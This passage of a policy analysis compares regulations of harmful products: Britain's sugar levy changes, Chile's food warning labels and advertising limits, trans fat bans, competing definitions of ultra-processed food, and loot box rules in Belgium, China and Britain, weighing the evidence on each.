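The changes will bring another 12% of the soft drinks market within the levy's scope, but the IFS expects them to reduce average purchases by only 0.3 calories per person per day. This is partly because a company can avoid the levy by cutting a drink's sugar from 4.9 to 4.4 grams per 100ml, a reduction of a tenth. If it raised the price instead, sugar purchases would fall by the same amount once one buyer in ten switched to a sugar-free drink. Reformulation can therefore reduce sugar by less than a price increase would, even though it accounted for most of the levy's original success.

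Lowering the threshold also makes the sweetest drinks relatively cheaper, because the tax on them doesn't change. IFS calculates that raising the top rate by about 7p a litre would have the same average effect as the planned changes. It would have a larger effect on the households that get the largest share of their calories from sugar, cutting their purchases by 0.62 calories per person per day, compared with 0.42 under the planned changes.

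In October 2026 Germany approved a draft tax with a similar design, in which rates rise with sugar content (Henry, 2026, *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks*). It did so despite an open letter against the plan that more than 300 drinks companies had signed in June (Holland, 2026, *Drinks companies hit out at Germany's sugar tax plans*). The tax is due to start on 1 January 2028, the same day as the British changes (FoodBev Media, *Germany approves sugar tax on drinks from 2028*).

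## Chile's warning labels and advertising limits

Chile's Food Labelling and Advertising Law sets thresholds like the British levy, but a company whose product exceeds them must put a warning on the package and faces limits on how it can sell the product, rather than paying a tax. The government began work on the law in 2007, legislators passed it in 2012, and it took effect in June 2016, according to *The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law*. It had support from left and right despite heavy lobbying by the food industry (La Télé's *La loi anti-obésité du Chili réduit le surpoids infantile* (2026)).

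The law covers packaged food and drink with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. If a product has too much sugar, sodium, saturated fat or energy, its package must carry a black octagon with the words "alto en" ("high in") for each one. Schools may not sell products with an octagon or serve them in school meals. Companies may not advertise these products on programmes or websites where more than 20% of the audience is under 14 (*An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising*), or promote them anywhere with cartoon characters, toys, contests or other things that appeal to children (*Front-of-Pack Labeling in Chile* has a longer list). Since June 2018, the law has also banned all television advertising of these products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

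Chile phased in the limits in three steps, in June 2016, 2018 and 2019, because the industry had asked for time to adjust. For solid food, the sugar limit fell from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 15 and then to 10. Small producers got three extra years. A company that gets a product under the limits avoids the labels, the advertising rules and the school ban.

### What households bought

The main evidence comes from households that record their grocery shopping for the market research company Kantar. *Changes in food purchases after the Chilean policies on food labelling* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,381 urban households from January 2015 to December 2017, with each purchase matched to the nutrition information on the package. It compares what people bought in the 18 months after the law with what would be projected from the trend in the 18 months before. A follow-up by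 largely the same team, *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (2024), covers 2,844 households from July 2013 to June 2019.

| Total purchases, compared with the counterfactual | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | −10.2% | −20% |
| Sodium | −4.7% | −14% |
| Saturated fat | −3.9% | −10% |
| Calories | −3.5% | −8% |

The reduction was 16 calories per person per day in the first phase and about 36 in the second. Drinks accounted for most of the fall in sugar. In the first phase, calories from food alone did not fall significantly. Nobody has measured purchases under the final limits, because mass protests in October 2019 and then the pandemic disrupted what people could buy.

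Purchases of labelled products fell much further than total purchases. In the first phase, people bought 49 fewer calories a day from products over the limits and 33 more from products under them. The increase offset two-thirds of the reduction, but part of it came from companies changing their recipes rather than shoppers changing what they bought. If a company cuts the sugar in a drink from 7 grams per 100 ml to 5.5, the drink loses its label, and a household that keeps buying it appears to have switched from a labelled drink to an unlabelled one.

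As with the British levy, the estimates depend on which earlier trend the researchers project. Suppose people bought 500 calories of packaged food a day when a law began and 470 two years later. If purchases had been flat for the previous three years, the law seems to have cut them by 30 calories. If they had been falling by 15 a year over the last 18 months, the same data show no effect.

The estimated fall in calories in Chile depended partly on the baseline. The 2024 study used three years of purchases before the law, and calories also fell with baselines of between 24 and 42 months. With an 18-month baseline, the second-phase fall in total calories disappeared. Extending an 18-month trend for up to three years is risky, and Taillie and colleagues point out that purchases of unhealthy products dipped slightly in those 18 months after rising for at least a decade. The longer baseline is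 therefore more believable, though it includes October 2014, when Chile changed its tax on sugary drinks, and the researchers had to adjust for that change.

Some of the apparent improvement between the two columns of the table comes from a change in method. When the team reanalysed the first phase with the longer baseline and a stricter definition of a labelled product, it found a larger fall in calories than it had originally.

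The University of Chile institute that took part in most of these evaluations also helped design the law, so an outside check is valuable. Taillie and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Barahona and colleagues, which found that purchases of sugar and calories by Walmart's Chilean customers fell by 7% to 9% over two years. That drop is close to the Kantar result for sugar and larger than the first-phase result for calories.

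### Recipes that followed the limits down

Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, examined whether companies kept changing their recipes as the limits tightened. Researchers photographed packages in Santiago supermarkets each January and February in five of the years from 2015 to 2020. The analysis covers about 2,400 to 3,900 best-selling products per period. It applies the final limits to every period, so a 2016 product counts as "high in" if it would have needed a label in 2020.

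By that standard, 70.8% of products were over a limit before the law, 63.4% in 2017, 54.5% in 2019 and 52.5% in 2020. The share fell by about half among liquids, from 51.9% to 26.1%, but only from 80.5% to 66.8% among solid foods.

The amounts of sugar and sodium in products show how closely some companies followed the schedule. In the table, the upper quartile is the amount that a quarter of products exceed, and the median is the amount that half exceed.

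| Amount per 100 g or 100 ml | Before the law | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sugar limit, solid food** | none | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Breakfast cereals, median | 22.0 g | 19.0 g | 14.0 g | 9.5 g |
| Breakfast cereals, upper quartile | 30.0 g | 22.0 g | 24.0 g | 29.9 g |
| Yogurts, upper quartile | 13.1 g | 13.1 g | 10.0 g | 9.9 g |
| **Sugar limit, drinks** | none | 6 g | 5 g | 5 g |
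| Drinks, upper quartile | 8.0 g | 5.6 g | 4.8 g | 4.8 g |
| **Sodium limit, solid food** | none | 800 mg | 500 mg | 400 mg |
| Savoury baked products, upper quartile | 581 mg | 591 mg | 399 mg | 394 mg |
| Sausages, median | 899 mg | 789 mg | 790 mg | 790 mg |

The median cereal stayed just under each new limit. Makers of savoury baked products seem to have planned further ahead. In early 2019, when the sodium limit was still 500 mg, the upper quartile for their products was already 399 mg, just under the limit due that June. Announcing the later limits in advance apparently let companies change a recipe once instead of twice.

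Sausage makers cut sodium enough to meet the first limit and then stopped cutting. The sweetest cereals are more worrying, because their upper quartile for sugar fell to 22.0 grams when the limit was 22.5, then rose almost to its original level as the limit fell to 10. The sample of products changed from year to year, so this doesn't prove that any company put sugar back. But companies would have reason to, because cereals with 22 and 30 grams get the same sugar label once the limit is 10. Sweets hardly changed, and the median sweet baked product had slightly more sugar in 2020 than before the law.

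Before the first deadline in June 2016, companies had changed the recipes of fewer than 2% of products in large Santiago supermarkets to avoid a label, according to *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change* (Sehgal, Ng and colleagues, 2026). In Britain, by contrast, manufacturers had changed many drinks before the levy took effect.

Sehgal and colleagues also attribute part of the fall in sugar from drinks to makers and part to buyers. Sugar from drinks fell from 17.1 grams per person per day before the law to 13.2 in the first phase and 11.2 in the second. These before-and-after figures are not adjusted for any earlier trend.

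| Part of the fall, in grams per person per day | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| New recipes for existing drinks | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| People buying less | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total fall, including other causes | 3.9 | 2.0 |

In the second phase, people switching to drinks with less sugar accounted for another 1.1 grams. Companies seem to have made most of their changes early, while buyers kept adjusting. However, if a company relaunches a drink with less sugar under a new barcode, the method counts a discontinued product and a new one instead of a new recipe. More than four in ten high-sugar drinks disappeared between the period before the law and the first phase, so the study may well understate what companies did. About a quarter of the overall fall also combines changes in recipes and purchases that the method cannot separate.

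Sweeteners replaced much of the missing sugar. The share of products containing them rose from 37.9% to 43.6% in the first phase (University of Chile's *Food Labeling Law*). The drinks people bought contained less sugar but were just as sweet overall, according to Global Food Research Program's *Chileans bought less sugar, salt, saturated fat, and calories*. If the law is meant to wean children off very sweet drinks, it has not done so. Mexico addressed this gap in 2020 by requiring a warning that children should avoid sweeteners (*Mexico’s Experience in Building a Toolkit for Obesity and Noncommunicable Diseases Prevention*).

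Other companies accepted the label and changed the package. Kellogg's took the cartoon mascot off its Zucaritas cereal, which now carries warnings for calories and sugar. Kinder Surprise eggs, which contain a toy, left the Chilean market. In 2020, 94% of the products that needed labels had correct ones.

### Label, advertising or schools

The label, the advertising limits and the school ban apply to the same products and took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers can estimate only their combined effect. To separate the effects, researchers would need a place that had the label but not the advertising rules, or a period when only one of the measures changed. The 2018 ban on daytime television advertising could have provided such a period, but stricter nutrient limits took effect at the same time.

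Experiments can test a label by itself. Taillie and colleagues cite a Canadian study of shoppers in an experimental store, where "high in" warnings similar to Chile's reduced the calories, sugar and sodium people bought by about as much as the Chilean law did. This makes it plausible that the label caused much of the law's effect. But the similar size could be a coincidence, because people in an experiment see the warning for the first time and know that someone is watching what they buy, and manufacturers don't change their products in response.

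Labels might also lose their effect as people get used to them. By 2020, 63% of packaged products in Chilean supermarkets had at least one, and mothers told researchers that they were paying less attention. Warnings are also less useful for choosing between products when most products have them. Yet the labels' effect on purchases showed no sign of fading by mid-2019, and switching between drinks became more important in the second phase. The number of labels on each product may have helped sustain the effect. In the second phase, people bought fewer calories from foods with two or more warnings and more from foods with only one.

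The rules clearly reduced advertising. Children saw 73% fewer television advertisements for unhealthy food and drink, according to the Global Food Research Program. *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better* reports that the daytime ban improved on the original rules. One likely reason is that children also watch programmes made for adults. The daytime ban doesn't cover online advertising, but the rules against appealing to children do.

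The effect of fewer advertisements on what children ate is less clear. *TV advertising and dietary intake in adolescents* compares teenagers' diets in 2016 and 2017 and finds no evidence that seeing fewer advertisements explained the changes. Only teenagers who had seen relatively few advertisements beforehand cut back on labelled products. If the advertising limits had been responsible, those who had seen the most advertisements should have changed most. However, a year may be too short to reverse the effects of advertising seen throughout childhood.

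The best clue to the school ban's effect is where children's diets changed. *The impact of Chile’s multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the availability of labelled products in public schools fell by nearly 80% and children consumed less of the regulated nutrients, particularly at school. The Kantar data mostly don't capture this because they record what households bring home. The ban could therefore have helped children without contributing much to the purchase results.

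### Children's weight

Paraje and colleagues provide the first estimate of the law's effect on children's weight. They used school records for 321,597 children aged 4 to 6 and compared those who started prekindergarten in 2012 and 2013, and finished first grade before the law, with those who started in 2014 and 2015:

effect = change in excess weight among exposed children − change among unexposed children

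Children who had lived under the law for 18 months were less likely to be overweight or obese, by 2.85% for girls and 2.40% for boys. About half of all children were overweight or obese at the start, so these relative reductions come to roughly 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points. Average body mass index fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is perhaps 50 or 60 grams for a child that age. Eating 16 fewer calories a day could easily produce that change, so an effect of this size is more believable than the 8% fall in obesity among British girls.

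The comparison works only if the two groups would have gained weight at the same rate without the law. Before the law, boys who started in 2014 were on much the same path as earlier boys. Girls who started in 2014 seem to have been gaining weight slightly faster than earlier girls, which would tend to hide a benefit but also means that the groups were not fully comparable. Earlier trends can't be checked for the children with 18 months of exposure, because schools had weighed them only once before the law. Boys also benefited almost as much from 6 months as from 18, although longer exposure should have had a larger effect.

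Paraje and colleagues found no significant effect in rural areas or among children whose mothers had not finished high school. These groups were small, so the study may have missed a small benefit in some of them. Household purchases, however, fell by similar amounts among richer and poorer families in the second phase.

However, Von Hippel and Bogolasky Fliman (2024) examined the same school records from 2013 to 2019 and found no sustained decline in overweight or obesity after the law, according to Xing and Wu's *Institutional gatekeeping of food and beverage marketing in schools and youth sport* (2026). The two results are compatible if the law slowed a rise without reversing it, and an effect of little more than one percentage point is hard to detect among other changes in a national trend. Childhood obesity fell from 24.6% in 2016 to 23.3% in 2023, according to *Changes in Children’s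 Adherence to Sustainable Healthy Diets*, but the pandemic occurred between those years.

The law may have done more for children's weight after the limits tightened in 2018 and 2019, since purchases fell further in the second phase. Paraje and colleagues could not test this with their method, because children who started prekindergarten from 2016 onwards have no school weight record from before the law.

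## Limits on ingredients: trans fat and ultra-processed food

In Chile, a company can keep selling a very sweet cereal as long as the box carries a warning. A limit on an ingredient is stricter, because it forces the company to change the recipe or stop selling the product. Limits on trans fat are among the clearest successes in food regulation. Some governments now want to restrict ultra-processed food too, but they first have to decide which foods count.

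### How trans fat got into food

Vegetable oil is liquid because its molecules are bent and pack together badly. If a manufacturer treats the oil with hydrogen and stops partway, some of the molecules straighten into what chemists call the trans form, and the oil becomes a soft solid. This partially hydrogenated oil is cheap, keeps for a long time and withstands repeated frying. Food companies used more and more of it from the 1960s to the 1980s as they moved away from animal fats and tropical oils on the advice of health authorities, according to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*.

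The advice backfired. In a 1990 trial that the same review describes, 59 healthy people ate three diets for three weeks each. The diets differed in the fat that supplied a tenth of the calories. Compared with oleic acid, the main fat in olive oil, trans fat raised LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and lowered HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk. Saturated fat raised LDL even more but did not lower HDL.

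Denmark passed the first national limit on industrially produced trans fat in 2003 (*Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*). It allows no more than 2% of the fat in any food to be industrial trans fat, so a pastry with 20 grams of fat can contain at most 0.4 grams of industrial trans fat. The limit took effect in January 2004 and doesn't apply to the small amounts of trans fat that occur naturally in milk and beef.

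The United States began by requiring food labels to list trans fat from 2006. Manufacturers could print "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram, so someone who ate several servings could still eat a gram or more. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a maximum of 1% of calories, or about 2.2 grams a day for someone who eats 2,000 calories. New York City and other local governments restricted trans fat in restaurants. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determined that partially hydrogenated oil was not "generally recognized as safe", which amounted to a national ban, and Canada also banned it. In 2018 the WHO called for all countries to eliminate industrial trans fat by 2023. By 2019 about 40 countries had compulsory limits.

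### Fewer heart attacks

The best evidence that these limits prevented disease comes from New York State, where some counties restricted trans fat in restaurants from 2007. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* summarizes a study by Brandt and colleagues (2017) that compared 11 counties with restrictions to 25 similarly urban counties without them. The study tracked hospital admissions for heart attack and stroke from 2002 to 2013 and allowed for each county's earlier trend. Three or more years after the restrictions began, admissions were 6.2% lower than expected from the comparison counties, with a margin of error from 3.2% to 9.2%. Admissions for heart attack alone were 7.8% lower. Stroke admissions were 3.6% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

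The comparison group makes this study stronger than most of the evidence on sugar taxes. National labelling of packaged food began just before the restrictions, but it applied in both groups of counties, so it can't easily explain the difference. Local policies could explain it, because most people in the restricted counties lived in New York City, which also made chain restaurants display calorie counts from 2008. Commuting also blurs the comparison, since people from unrestricted counties eat lunch in the city, but the researchers adjusted for that.

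The Danish evidence is less direct. *Quantifying benefits of the Danish transfat ban for coronary heart disease mortality* reports that Danes' intake of industrial trans fat fell by about 90% between 1991 and 2007. It estimates that this change accounted for about 1,200 fewer deaths, or 11% of the total fall in deaths from coronary heart disease. But the period starts more than a decade before the limit took effect, so the estimate also includes the effect of any cuts that companies made voluntarily. The researchers acknowledge that they did not estimate what would have happened without the ban.

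Kitchens could have responded to the restrictions by returning to saturated fat. Angell and colleagues (2012), cited in *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, compared what customers bought at New York's fast-food chains before and after the restrictions. The average purchase contained 83% less trans fat afterwards and only about half a gram more saturated fat. *Trans Fatty Acid Intakes and Food Sources in the U.S. Population* describes how manufacturers of packaged food developed new fats and modified existing ones.

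### Why this limit was easy

Trans fat is a single substance that a laboratory can measure. Feeding trials had shown what it does to cholesterol, so regulators didn't have to rely on surveys of what people remembered eating. Restaurants could buy other oils, and most customers probably couldn't tell the difference.

The companies also had little reason to resist for long. Trans fat gave biscuits texture and a long shelf life, and once another fat could do the same, manufacturers could sell as many biscuits as before. A company that removes sugar from a drink, by contrast, risks losing customers, because sugar helps sell the drink. The trans fat limit made food less harmful without making it less appealing. That is easier than making a product less absorbing, which was the aim of most of the gambling rules.

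### Which foods are ultra-processed

Researchers usually define ultra-processed food with NOVA, a classification developed by nutrition scientists at the University of São Paulo. It puts foods in four groups. *Paracelsus Weeps* (Klatt, 2026) illustrates them with corn. Corn is in group 1, whole foods, and salt is in group 2, cooking ingredients. Ordinary corn chips combine the two and are in group 3. Cheese-flavoured corn chips with an artificial flavour and a preservative are in group 4, ultra-processed food. This group also typically includes soft drinks, packaged snacks and ready-made frozen dishes, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

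Klatt, a nutrition researcher, objects that group 4 lumps together foods with little in common except an additive. Two brands of chickpea pasta have similar nutritional values, and factories grind and extrude both. The one made only from chickpeas counts as unprocessed, while the one that also contains pea starch and xanthan gum, a thickener, counts as ultra-processed. Unsweetened almond milk with an emulsifier is ultra-processed, while potato chips and chocolate milk with plenty of sugar may not be. Klatt also doubts the studies that link the category to disease. Many rely on questionnaires that record how often people eat corn chips but not whether the chips contained a preservative, so the researchers have to guess which group the chips belong to.

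NOVA's defenders reply that it describes diets rather than individual products. On this view, an additive marks a food as one that a company formulated for sale and profit, and the additive itself need not be harmful. A diet of mostly such food can be bad for people even if some items in it are fine. Hall's feeding trial partly supports this, since people ate far more on the ultra-processed diet. In *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, even Mayne (2026), a former FDA official who criticizes the category's use on labels, sees broad agreement that people should eat less ultra-processed food overall.

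That is a good defence of NOVA as a research tool and as a basis for general advice, but a law has to classify individual products. A school can know that a diet high in ultra-processed food is unhealthy without knowing whether it may serve a particular yogurt.

### California's two-part test

The California Legislature's *AB 1264* (2025), which the governor signed in October 2025, deals with part of this problem by looking at nutrition as well as additives. A food is ultra-processed under the law if it contains one of eight kinds of additive, such as an emulsifier, a thickener, a colour or a flavouring, and also meets at least one of these conditions:

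- saturated fat supplies 10% or more of its calories
- added sugar supplies 10% or more of its calories
- it has at least 1 milligram of sodium per calorie
- it contains a nonnutritive sweetener, such as sucralose, or one of several other listed sweeteners

Salt, natural colours and many natural seasonings don't count as additives for this purpose. Milk and minimally processed foods are exempt.

A 150-calorie fat-free yogurt thickened with pectin is ultra-processed if it has 12 grams of added sugar, which at about 4 calories a gram supply 32% of its calories. With 3 grams, the share is 8% and the yogurt is not ultra-processed. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to get below 3.75 grams, or 10%, much as British drinks companies aimed for just under 5. But replacing the sugar with sucralose, as many companies did in Britain and Chile, wouldn't work, because the sweetener would also make the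 yogurt ultra-processed.

The state health department has until June 2028 to decide which of the foods that meet this definition are "of concern" and must be removed from schools. It must consider whether other governments have banned an additive or required warnings about it, whether good evidence links it to disease, and whether it may contribute to "food addiction". The department may also restrict other foods that contain the listed additives. By July 2029, schools must begin phasing out the foods it chooses. Suppliers must stop offering them in 2032, and school meals can't include them from July 2035.

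California's legislature has left the hardest decision to officials. Denmark's limit took effect within about a year of becoming law, while California's final deadline is almost ten years after the signing. Schools need time to change suppliers, but much of the early delay exists because nobody has yet settled which products the law will remove.

### A federal definition for research only

The federal government has been slower to settle on even a draft definition. In July 2025, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture asked for help with it in *Ultra-Processed Foods; Request for Information*. PBS News' *Why experts are pushing RFK Jr. to release a federal definition* (2026) reported that more than 100 experts urged the White House in October 2026 to release the result. An earlier version would have covered most packaged bread, according to Gounder's *Most packaged bread could soon count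 as ultra-processed* (2026).

The government published its draft on 2 December 2026. Bevlab's *Federal Ultra-Processed Food Draft Flags Every Sucralose Energy Drink* (2026) quotes the wording. Under the draft, any processed food with a nonnutritive sweetener or a certified colour, such as Red 40, is ultra-processed, without exception. So is a food with a chemical preservative or an added ingredient that gives it sweetness, flavour or texture, unless it is exempt. The exemptions cover infant formula, medical foods, single-ingredient foods, simply processed whole foods and anything that meets the FDA's definition of "healthy".

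| | NOVA | California law | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sugar, salt and fat content matter? | No | Yes | Only for the "healthy" exemption |
| Fat-free yogurt with pectin and 3 g of added sugar in 150 calories | Ultra-processed | Not ultra-processed | Ultra-processed |
| Current use | Research and dietary advice | First step in choosing foods to remove from schools | Research |

The yogurt fails the federal test because the FDA limits a "healthy" yogurt to 2.5 grams of added sugar. Mayne points out that pectin is a fibre found naturally in citrus fruit, and that studies associate yogurt with a lower risk of chronic disease.

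Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, estimated that the proposed definition of ultra-processed food could cover about 70% of the food in American grocery stores. A warning label based on it would be at least as common as Chile's and no more useful for choosing between products. Crawford (2026) reports in *Trump administration proposes UPF definition as industry warns of unintended consequences* that industry groups have warned of confusion and higher costs.

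For now the definition has no legal force. Kennedy said it was only for research, though it could lead to restrictions such as package warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump administration proposes new school lunch rules* (2026). The draft advises states not to put the definition into law and asks people not to cite it in litigation as a unified definition. The public has 30 days to comment.

Mayne thinks a mandatory "ultra-processed" label would face a serious constitutional challenge, because the government would be forcing companies to say something about their products that the science may not support. The FDA considers the additives in question safe. It would have to ban any it thought unsafe, as it did with partially hydrogenated oil.

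On the same day, the government proposed rules for school meals that would cap sugar, forbid artificial sweeteners and eliminate deep-fried food. Mayne notes that these rules won't use the new definition. Thousands of school kitchens would have to follow them, and officials chose limits that a cook can check.

### Food makers in court

The breadth of the category has also been a problem for people suing food companies. Brian Martinez, who has type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease, sued Kraft Heinz, PepsiCo and others in December 2024 for failing to warn consumers about ultra-processed food. His suit compared the industry to tobacco companies (O’Brien, 2026, *‘Woefully deficient’ case over UPFs again refused by Phila. judge*). A federal court in Philadelphia dismissed it in 2025 and permanently dismissed an amended version in mid-2026. It ruled that Martinez could not show that the companies'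 products had caused his illnesses (Zimmerman, 2026, *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*).

Almost anyone with a disease linked to diet would have trouble proving such a claim. A person eats thousands of products over the years, from many companies, along with plenty of other food that could contribute to diabetes.

San Francisco took another approach in December 2025, when it sued several large food companies, alleging a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community as a whole. The city may not have to trace one resident's diabetes to particular snacks, but it will still have to show which products caused the harm. So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. The city kept it in state court, but a judge refused its request to recover the $83,000 it spent doing so (O’Brien (2026), in *Judge denies San Francisco’s $83K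 request in UPF suit*).

### A test that tracks the harm

The federal draft is easy to apply because an inspector usually only has to read the list of ingredients. But the ingredients it counts are a poor guide to which foods do harm. The test for trans fat was also easy to apply, and it measured the harmful substance itself, so a company could comply only by making its food safer.

If a design rule uses a poor test to decide which products comply, companies can satisfy it without helping anyone. Klatt expects that makers of sugary drinks and packaged snacks could often remove the additives but keep the properties that make these products unhealthy, and that some of the food would then spoil sooner. California's test is better than NOVA's in this respect because it considers sugar, salt and saturated fat, though it also counts additives that may be harmless.

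Hall's follow-up trial may lead to a better test. If the final results match the early ones, a regulator could directly limit calorie density and combinations such as fat with sugar, both of which a laboratory could check. The federal draft includes a request for comments on whether objective measurements would classify foods better than a list of ingredients.

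## Digital games: Belgium's loot box ban and China's playing-time limits

A video game is harder to inspect than a drinks factory or a betting shop because it may come from a small studio on another continent, reach a phone through an app store and change with the next update. Belgium and China have still applied strict rules to games. Belgium used its gambling law against the random prizes sold in many games, and China limited how long children may play. Companion chatbots reach many of their users through the same app stores, so the ways these rules failed are relevant to chatbots too.

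### Paying for a random prize

A loot box is anything a player buys inside a video game to get a random reward, such as a weapon or a costume. Some games sell packs of cards or spins of a wheel, and in others players pay to summon a random character, a system called gacha. *Loot Box State of Play 2023* (Xiao, 2023) reports that about 75% of the highest-earning mobile games in Western countries and about 90% in East Asia sell loot boxes. In a 2022 survey, 24% of British children aged 11 to 16 said they had bought one.

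Like a slot machine, a loot box takes money, usually gives a disappointing result, and lets the player try again immediately. But in many games players can't sell what they win, so the return to player is zero in money terms, although they may enjoy what they get.

Many games also have a "pity timer", which guarantees a rare reward after a run of failures. In one Chinese game, a player who gets nothing rare from nine boxes always gets a rare reward from the tenth. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) found that 60 of 91 top-earning Chinese games with loot boxes disclosed a pity timer. A slot machine player who thinks a win is due after many losses is mistaken, but in these games the belief is correct. Xiao and colleagues suggest that players might carry the belief over to real gambling.

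Spending on loot boxes is also concentrated. In one popular game, the top 1% of Chinese spenders accounted for 26.3% of loot box revenue, compared with 37.4% from the top 1% of accounts in British online gambling.

In surveys, people who spend more on loot boxes consistently have more gambling problems, but this may be because problem gamblers are drawn to loot boxes. In two newer studies that followed young people for six months, those who bought loot boxes were more likely to gamble later. This is better evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling, though a taste for risk could still explain both habits.

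### Belgium applies its gambling law

In 2017 players protested against the loot boxes planned for *Star Wars: Battlefront II*, and Belgium's gambling regulator, the Gaming Commission, began an investigation. Its April 2018 report concluded that paid loot boxes were games of chance under a 1999 law, which covers any game with a wager, a chance of winning or losing, and an element of randomness (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). The Commission had no power to license loot boxes, so all were illegal, and it threatened companies with criminal prosecution.

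Most countries' gambling laws cover only prizes worth money, so a company can escape regulation by blocking trades between players, much as a drinks company can escape a levy by cutting sugar to 4.9 grams. *Gacha Game* (2022) describes a Dutch study that likened loot boxes with tradable prizes to slot machines and the rest to "small-scale bingo". Belgium's law applies whether or not players can trade the prizes.

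The Commission also tried to stop companies from using invented currencies to avoid the law. In many games, players buy gems or coins with real money and then spend them on loot boxes. In the Commission's view, quoted by National Law Review, a wager need not be money as long as it has some value to the player. According to GamesIndustry.biz, the Commission called these currencies "psychologically very sophisticated" because they hide how much a player is spending.

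Some companies removed loot boxes from the Belgian versions of their games, while others withdrew games or never released them there. For *Breaking Ban*, Leon Xiao, a researcher on video game law, examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022. He found that 82 still sold loot boxes despite the ban, a share no lower than is usual in Western countries without one.

The 82% figure covers only the 100 highest-earning games in Belgium, so it doesn't show what share of all game companies ignored the law. A game that left Belgium could not be in the sample, and one that stopped selling loot boxes may have earned too little to stay in the top 100. What counts as selling a loot box is also debatable. *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* (Karhulahti, 2022), whose author oversaw the study's peer review, gives the example of *Wild Rift*, where players could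 buy a pass, play to earn rewards, and exchange those rewards for the energy that opens a box.

The study also didn't measure how much Belgians spent. Karhulahti points out that Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining anyone, and that helmet use has since risen from 35% to 60%. An unenforced law can still change behaviour slowly. But cyclists benefit from wearing a helmet, while a game company that obeys the Belgian law loses revenue to competitors that break it.

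### Why enforcement failed

The Gaming Commission and Belgium's justice minister acknowledged that there were too many games to check. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, add that the Commission had the staff and budget to watch the traditional gambling industry, whereas many game companies are small and foreign. Britain's regulator could get imitation roulette withdrawn within two days because it licensed the bookmakers, but the Belgian Commission has no licence to revoke if a foreign game studio never held one.

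Xiao reports in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* that *Empires & Puzzles* and Roblox complied within weeks of press coverage of the study. Some companies may not have known about the rule, or they may have been responding to the bad publicity. Either way, being named by one researcher led them to comply when the threat of prosecution had not.

Players could also get around the ban themselves by changing the country setting of their App Store account, which let them download games unavailable in Belgium. One game blocked loot boxes for people who connected from Belgium, but the block temporarily failed at Brussels airport. Using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country, also got around the block. This shows that the block was easy to evade, but not how many Belgians evaded it.

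Apple is well placed to enforce such a rule because it decides which games Belgian iPhone owners can download from its app store. But Apple also takes 15% to 30% of each loot box sale, which *What are the odds?* identifies as a conflict of interest.

A Belgian court case nearly decided whether Apple is responsible for loot boxes in other companies' games. A man with a gambling problem sued Apple, rather than the Chinese publisher, after spending €67,813 in ten months on loot boxes in *Top War: Battle Game*. In January 2025 an Antwerp court ruled that the loot boxes were illegal gambling and that Apple had facilitated access to them. It then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Apple was protected by the immunity that companies usually have for hosting other people's content. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that the two sides settled and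 the question was withdrawn. It also reports that by December 2024 the Gaming Commission itself had concluded that a ban was "not desirable" and that safety measures would be better.

### Publishing the odds

Since May 2017, China has required companies to disclose the probability of each loot box reward, in the game or on its website. Xiao and colleagues checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in China in June 2020. Of the 91 with loot boxes, 87 had published odds somewhere, but only five showed them automatically on the page where players bought the box.

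The others used the freedom the law gave them. Most of the website disclosures were in a chronological list of news posts, where newer posts gradually buried them. In one game, players had to tap a picture of an incense burner to see the odds. In another, they had to ask a customer-service bot, which gave the odds only if they typed the word "probabilities" in English.

Even prominently displayed odds can be hard to use. One of the games gave a 0.5% chance of its rarest kind of reward. A player would need 200 boxes on average to get one, and if the odds never changed, 37% of players who bought 200 boxes would still not have one. Someone who reads "0.5%" is unlikely to work that out. In a survey that Xiao summarizes, 84.6% of Chinese loot box buyers had seen the odds, but 72.4% reported no change in their spending, while 19.3% said they spent less and 8.3% said they spent more.

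Taiwan began requiring companies to disclose loot box odds in 2023. South Korea did the same in 2024, with penalties of up to two years in prison. *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) reports that companies in Taiwan are complying poorly. China has also limited how many loot boxes a player can buy in a day, according to *Gacha Game*.

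### Britain's industry code

The British government decided in 2022 to let the industry regulate itself before considering a law. The trade association, Ukie, published a code in July 2023 and gave companies a year to comply. Xiao and Lund examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games from before and after the deadline, playing each for an hour and giving their age as 17 whenever a game asked.

No game with loot boxes asked for a parent's consent before letting a minor buy them. Only 23.5% disclosed before download that they contained loot boxes, and only 8.6% gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found. The 8.6% isn't comparable with China's 95.6%, because the Chinese study counted any game that published odds for at least one loot box. A 2021 check of Apple's own rule on odds is a fairer comparison, and it found published odds for 64% of British games with loot boxes.

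Ukie had promised that companies breaking the code would face severe fines and removal from app stores, according to the Royal Society (2025). The researchers sent Ukie and Apple evidence of violations in June 2024. Months later, all the reported games were still breaking the code and still on sale.

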